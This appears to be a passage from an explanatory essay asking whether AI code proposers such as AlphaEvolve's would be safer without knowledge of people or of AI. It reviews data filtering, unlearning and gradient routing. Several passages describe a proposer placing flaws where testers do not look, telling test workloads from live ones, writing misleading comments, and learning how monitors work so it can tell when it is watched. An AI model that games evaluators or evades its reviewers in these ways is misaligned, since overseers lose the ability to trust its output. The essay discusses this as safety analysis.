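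Comments have the same problem. One of AlphaEvolve's edits for matrix multiplication has a comment about starting from smaller random numbers, followed by a comment about increasing their scale slightly. The code below multiplies the scale by 0.2. The second comment is probably left over from one of the 15 successive edits that led to this version. It did no harm to the search, but it could mislead an engineer trying to learn from the program.

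Proposers also explain their edits. In the image-classifier example, the explanation gives one reason for enlarging the network and another for switching to AdamW. The evaluator would score both changes together. If accuracy rose, the larger network might have caused the gain while AdamW slightly reduced it. The score would support the edit as a whole but not the explanation, so a team that adopted AdamW elsewhere because of the explanation would be relying on an untested claim.

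The proposer's knowledge of people still matters for comments, variable names and explanations, because it could help the proposer mislead a reader. Users can avoid this by deleting comments, renaming variables automatically and discarding explanations, but they would lose some of the benefit of readable code.

Some checks depend on people reading the code. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a standard implementation of the main calculation in language models, by 32%. During the search, the researchers compared each edited version with the original on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which is also what an equivalence proof would establish. But people can make mistakes that a proof checker would not, and a proposer with a good model of the reviewers might predict which ones.

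### What an ignorant optimizer would add

Optimizers with or without knowledge of people can produce programs that fail on untested inputs, but they differ in where those failures are likely to be.

Suppose a flaw affects 1% of real situations, and testers test 500 of them. If the flaw is unrelated to how they chose their tests, the chance that at least one test reveals it is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. Now suppose the proposer can predict which situations testers neglect, and the flaw is among those, so it comes up in only 1 test in 10,000. The chance of finding it falls to about 5%, although it does just as much damage in use.

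Selection can also push an optimizer without this knowledge in the same direction, as it did with Ofria's digital organisms, but it responds only to tests that affect the score. It cannot prepare a program for separate tests, such as the recent workloads that Google held back for its scheduler. A frontier model has been trained on much writing about how engineers build test sets and could reasonably guess what such tests contain. Nothing suggests that Gemini did so in any of these three cases.

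A proposer that knew less would not make the 48-product method any more certain to be correct, because the exact check already establishes that. People can calculate from the table how much computation the method needs and how accurate it is. Kaporin's numerical solver also reached 48 products without a language model, but that does not make his result more trustworthy.

It would bring almost no benefit for the circuit either. Gemini proposed a simplification that synthesis tools independently found later in the design process. These tools turn Verilog into an arrangement of logic gates and have no model of people. The small remaining risk comes from properties that an equivalence proof doesn't cover, and a designer can check those by inspecting a rewrite that only removes bits.

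The scheduler is the one case where a proposer's ignorance would have some value, because the tests covered only a sample of cases. That value is small for a rule that takes only four numbers as input and fits on a few lines, and it has to outweigh a practical disadvantage. Google considered deep reinforcement learning, which could have trained a network on scheduling alone, but chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. The network would have contained no model of the testers, but nobody could have read its behaviour from its many weights, so a short formula from a well-informed proposer is easier to trust for this task.

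That judgement would change if Google evolved a scheduler of several hundred lines that could read job names and the time of day. Engineers could no longer plot its behaviour, and the program could distinguish a replayed workload from a live one. The testers' chance of finding a flaw could then be closer to 5% than to 99%.

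## Can a strong code proposer be built without this knowledge?

A proposer without this knowledge would be useful for a task like Google's scheduler only if it also wrote good programs. Frontier models write good programs partly because they learned from an enormous amount of human text, and researchers disagree about how much of that skill they would have without it.

### Learning to reason without people

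In his 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah accepted that AI can do some scientific work without modelling humans, such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science and engineering in general this way, because it would have to discover reasoning through an evolution-like search. Learning from humans seemed so much easier to him that he expected it to be the best approach in most cases.

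Garrabrant replied that developers know some things about how to make good decisions and could build those into the system. He wasn't very worried that the system would learn about humans from a design that humans had inspired. Shah agreed that this would help a little. He thought that every bit of good decision-making that developers specify speeds up the search, and that learning directly from people is the extreme case, which supplies the most bits. Garrabrant doubted that the way people actually make decisions is much more useful than their ideas about how one ought to make them. Shah thought it was, though without much confidence.

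Garrabrant's examples of systems that could work without models of people were a Go program that learns by playing against itself and perhaps a system that learns mathematics in a similar way. A listener pointed out that a computer with unlimited time could solve such problems by brute force. In principle, a computer could also search for programs this way, by running the evaluator on every possible program and keeping the best. But the 90 or so symbols on a keyboard can form about 10^195 strings of 100 characters, so the hard part is guessing which programs to try.

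AlphaTensor learned to guess well for one type of problem, with help from symmetries that its designers built in, much as Garrabrant suggested. AlphaEvolve, whose proposer was trained on text, then overtook it. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved the best known results for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication, although it is not specialised for that problem. The comparison favours learning from people, but not decisively, because AlphaEvolve benefited from three more years of progress in AI and Kaporin's numerical solver had already matched two of the 14 results without a language model.

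### Small models, large models and random edits

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, is the closest thing to a strong proposer with little knowledge of people. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems like this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it edits | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs needed | Millions | Thousands |
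| Material in the prompt | Earlier programs only | Instructions, scores, papers and other context |
| Effect of larger models | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve did significantly worse on matrix multiplication when run with a single small model instead of its usual mixture of small and large ones.

This shows that model quality matters for the kind of search AlphaEvolve does, but it is very little evidence about whether knowledge of people matters. The two systems differ in the length of the programs, the prompts and the models' training data, so nobody can attribute the improvement to any one of these. The small model in AlphaEvolve's own test was presumably a general language model too, in which case both versions had knowledge of people and the test measured only the effect of model strength. A larger model learns more about everything, including programming, but a 10-line function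 may have been too short for this to make a difference.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, reports a more useful experiment for this question. Its supplementary material compares three sources of new programs on the same task, writing a function that builds a large collection of number lists obeying certain rules. Mathematicians use such collections to construct other objects. The largest possible collection for this problem has 3,003 members.

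With Codey, Google's code model, FunSearch found the full collection in two of five runs. With StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, it never found the full collection but still improved on a published mathematical bound. The third version used no language model and made random changes to programs, such as inserting an operation or swapping one for another. None of its runs got within 240 members of the full collection, even after more than 50 million programs.

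The researchers had tuned these random changes to make some of FunSearch's best programs reachable, but they kept running into operations they had forgotten to allow. Prior knowledge of programming therefore helped a great deal. They also tried a conventional solver, which contains no learned knowledge. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each, with extra constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand, and it failed on the two largest problems, both of which FunSearch solved.

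Codey, one of FunSearch's language models, had probably learned a good deal about people before it was specialised for code, because it was built on PaLM 2, Google's general language model at the time. Novikov and colleagues nevertheless describe FunSearch's models as trained solely on code. StarCoder is a cleaner example of a model trained that way, although its training data included GitHub issues, in which programmers report bugs and argue about them.

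A proposer without this knowledge can make up for weaker suggestions by making more of them, if each one can be scored quickly. FunSearch needed about two million programs to find the full collection, at an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 with StarCoder. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single program. At that rate, scoring 5,000 programs takes 500,000 hours and scoring two million takes 200 million. Making up for missing knowledge with more programs therefore takes much more computing for tasks like training a neural network than for a mathematical puzzle whose solutions a laptop can check in a second.

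### Leaving text out of pretraining

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model is to delete it from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their filter works as follows:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents about the unwanted subject and lists their key terms.
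2. A simple program looks for those terms in every training document. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of them to need a closer look and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones to drop.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

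The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge, but no better than chance on a version of the biology test without answer choices to compare. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models modified after training to suppress the knowledge.

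However, a filtered model can still use a fact in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the relevant abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

For a program search, removing all text about AI systems from the training data moves the problem from the weights to the prompt. The model would lack what it might have read about such systems, but if a user ran it with AgenticEvolve's prompt, which openly describes the program search, it could still use that description. This is a real improvement because people can read a prompt but can't read weights. But they would also have to watch the comments and error messages from earlier programs that enter later prompts.

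### Text about AI

Filtering works best when the unwanted knowledge comes from a small, recognisable part of the data. Text about AI systems fits that description fairly well, and a model would learn from it what a language model is and how companies train and test one.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed this text from the data for another 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their blocklist covered general discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced with repeated samples of the remaining text to keep the total the same.

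One study tested whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly, using 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered it two choices. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The study also trained a model on the ordinary data plus synthetic stories in which AI systems behave well, with the stories making up about 1% of the total.

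| Model | Bad choices, questions based on articles | Bad choices, questions based on textbooks | Average on seven capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

The first two columns of results show the models right after pretraining, and the last column shows them after further training as assistants. The synthetic stories covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook results are better evidence that the effect generalises.

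Filtering reduced capability very little on average. The largest drop was on a test of spelling and other facts about individual characters, from 0.33 to 0.28, and the score on school mathematics did not change. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so small differences could be chance. None of the seven tests measures programming, and the models were weak, scoring only 35% on school mathematics. Running the filtered and unfiltered models as proposers on a simple task could show whether text about AI helps with writing programs, but neither would be a good proposer.

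The behavioural results are also less dramatic than they look. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the ordinary model had almost no preference. The questions test which of two written options a model picks, not what it would do with tools and a real opportunity. Because they spell out the situation, they also can't show whether the filtered model would have recognised it by itself.

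Some self-knowledge will probably return. The filter deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place. Developers also have to train a model to follow instructions before it is much use as a proposer, and they usually do this by training it to play an AI assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found that the assistant's own perspective comes largely from that stage, so a model could acquire the idea of itself there even if its pretraining data never mentioned AI. Developers who wanted to avoid this could train the proposer only to return edits in the required format, with no conversation.

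Some tasks also need the missing knowledge. A proposer that has never read about language models would be at a disadvantage in tuning Gemma's training settings, and a filter that removed technical papers about neural networks might also remove the advice to use AdamW. Neither loss should matter for circle packing.

### Knowledge of people

More than 9% of the data contains knowledge of people. Novels, news, forum posts and instruction manuals all contain it, so a filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little ordinary text.

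Developers could train a proposer only on code, but its training data would still include comments, bug reports and variable names. Even code without any of these reflects its users. A function that removes spaces from credit card numbers before checking them exists because people type the spaces. A model trained on thousands of such functions would learn something about how people behave and what programmers remember to check.

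Synthetic data can avoid this if a simple procedure generates it, as with AlphaTensor's random examples. Similarly, one could generate random programs, run them, and train a model to predict their output. That would teach the model the rules of a programming language but not the useful habits people have developed in it, such as which method to try first on an unfamiliar problem. Most synthetic text now comes from other language models and reflects their knowledge of people. The stories that Tice and colleagues added came from six such models.

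Training only on text from before a certain date removes a different kind of knowledge. A model that had read nothing written after 2016 could not know about ChatGPT, AlphaEvolve or the methods companies use to test language models, and nobody would need a classifier to decide what to exclude. It would still know a lot about people. It would also have read many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers, such as HAL 9000 from the 1968 film, but nothing about real ones.

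The cutoff date also excludes programming knowledge. Researchers introduced AdamW in 2017, and AlphaEvolve's image-classifier example uses JAX, a Google library from 2018. A user could paste the documentation for both into the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the model could use it. But the model would have read no examples of experienced programmers using AdamW or JAX, and the user would have to know which libraries to include.

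These restrictions can make a proposer know much less about people than Gemini does. Only a procedure like AlphaTensor's produces a proposer with no such knowledge, and so far it has worked for narrow problems.

### Paying for a separate model

Steven Byrnes, who had proposed the self-unaware oracle, asked Garrabrant and Shah what use an AI without human models would be. It seemed uncompetitive to him if it couldn't interact with people, and it couldn't help much with making other AI safe. Shah agreed that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. Garrabrant hoped that knowledge of science alone might be enough for something important, but he admitted he had no good explanation of how.

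A code proposer faces an easier test, because it only has to compete with other proposers on tasks that have an evaluator. Its main disadvantage is that it has no other use. A company trains a frontier model once and sells it for email, research and programming, whereas a filtered proposer needs its own training run.

Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their runs took 20,000 hours on a single H100 AI chip, which comes to $40,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model with 50 times as many parameters, trained on 30 times as much text, would need about 1,500 times the computation and cost $60 million. That is a lot to pay for a model that does one job, unless the job is valuable enough or regulators require it. Removing what an existing frontier model shouldn't know would be much cheaper.

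### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. Most methods adjust the weights so that the model does badly on the unwanted material but keeps its performance on everything else. The simplest method runs ordinary training in reverse on the documents the model should forget.

A model that gives wrong answers may still contain the right ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and θ the trained weights, which depend on Y because the training text contained it. An unlearning method U has removed the answer only if

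I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, someone who studied the new weights would learn nothing about which year is correct.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the remaining facts, retraining on the others could not bring them back.

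They did come back. The researchers measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

and found at least 88% for every method they tested on knowledge from pretraining, as long as unlearning had not damaged the model's other abilities by more than 5%. They worked mainly with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose that the original model scores 90% on multiple-choice questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 79%. Guessing would give 25%, so about five sixths of the original advantage over guessing has returned.

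Later methods have not solved the problem. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 published methods that change the weights, and none demonstrably removed a secret. Some left it easy to extract and others broke the model. One trained the model to refuse, which resisted attempts to extract the secret but didn't show that the secret was gone. The only approach that made the model forget selectively corrupted its input and left the weights unchanged. The secrets were invented personal details such as dates of birth, so the researchers had to add them after pretraining. Deeb and Roger had found that unlearning looks more robust for facts added this late than for facts from pretraining, which makes the failures more striking.

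Yu and colleagues also tested models that work as agents, with tools and access to stored documents. A model could keep a secret out of its final answer while the secret still appeared in the text its tools returned. Reading only an agentic proposer's finished programs could similarly miss signs that it still knows about its testers.

Such a strict test is still relevant to a proposer that nobody is attacking, because hidden knowledge can return without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject, and it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models stayed as ignorant as before. If Google trained an unlearned Gemini on successful programs from earlier searches, the training could bring back the knowledge Google had tried to remove.

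All of these experiments also concern individual facts or one scientific subject. Making a model unlearn what it knows about people would mean removing knowledge that most of its training text helped to form and that many of its other abilities probably rely on.

### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Developers could instead decide before training where the unwanted knowledge will go. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a method of this type, called gradient routing, in 2024. In a simple version, developers set aside some of the weights and label the documents about the unwanted subject. When the model reads a labelled document d, training changes only the reserved weights:

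θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η · ∂L(d)/∂θ_reserved

Here L(d) is the model's error in predicting the document and η is the size of the step. This step leaves the other weights unchanged, and they learn from the remaining documents. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

This would produce two models from a single training run. Google could sell the complete Gemini as an assistant and use the reduced one as a proposer, avoiding most of the cost of a separate model. In their experiments, mostly with small models, Cloud and colleagues also found that the reserved weights tended to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled documents. Filtering lacks this protection, because the whole model trains on any document the filter misses.

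The method looks promising for removing knowledge of AI systems. Deleting the reserved weights could still damage the rest of the model if the other weights depend on them, and users could still supply facts about AI in their prompts, as they could with a filtered model. To remove knowledge of people, developers would have to label nearly all ordinary text. Most of the learning would take place in the reserved weights, and deleting them would leave little more than a model trained on the remaining data, such as code.

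### What ignorance would cost in safety

Even if someone built a strong proposer that knew almost nothing about people, it would be worse than a frontier model at noticing what its user meant. For example, a user who wants a faster sorting function might write an evaluator that checks the order of the output and measures the time. The fastest program might overwrite the original list. A proposer with some idea of how programmers work could guess that the rest of the software still needs that list and sort a copy. A proposer without that knowledge would have only the score to learn from, and the score doesn't depend on whether the original list is preserved.

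A proposer that understands people can also tell them about a problem, as AlphaEvolve's proposer did when it explained its plan to manipulate the simulated guards. It might write a misleading comment instead, but a proposer needs that understanding to write a useful warning.

An optimizer without this knowledge also could not recognise a harmful request. Suppose a user asks for the schedule of login attempts that covers the most passwords without setting off an alarm. The optimizer would treat this as a scheduling problem with a clear score. A frontier model could see that the user probably wants to break into other people's accounts, and refuse.

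Some evidence suggests that models benefit from reading about bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues report that two research groups filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and that after safety training their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't require specific knowledge. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for why adding stories worked better than removing text. In many of the stories, the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations. They still expect filtering to help with some subjects, such as how people monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching.

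Developers could recover some of these benefits by using two models. Before the search begins, a frontier model would read the task, refuse harmful requests and point out gaps in the evaluator. An ignorant proposer would then write the programs. The frontier model would never edit a program, so it could not fit one to the habits of the reviewers. But it would judge the task before anyone knew which programs the search would find. If it also checked the programs, its judgement would become part of the score. And the more of the user's intentions it wrote into the proposer's prompt, the more the proposer would learn about the user.
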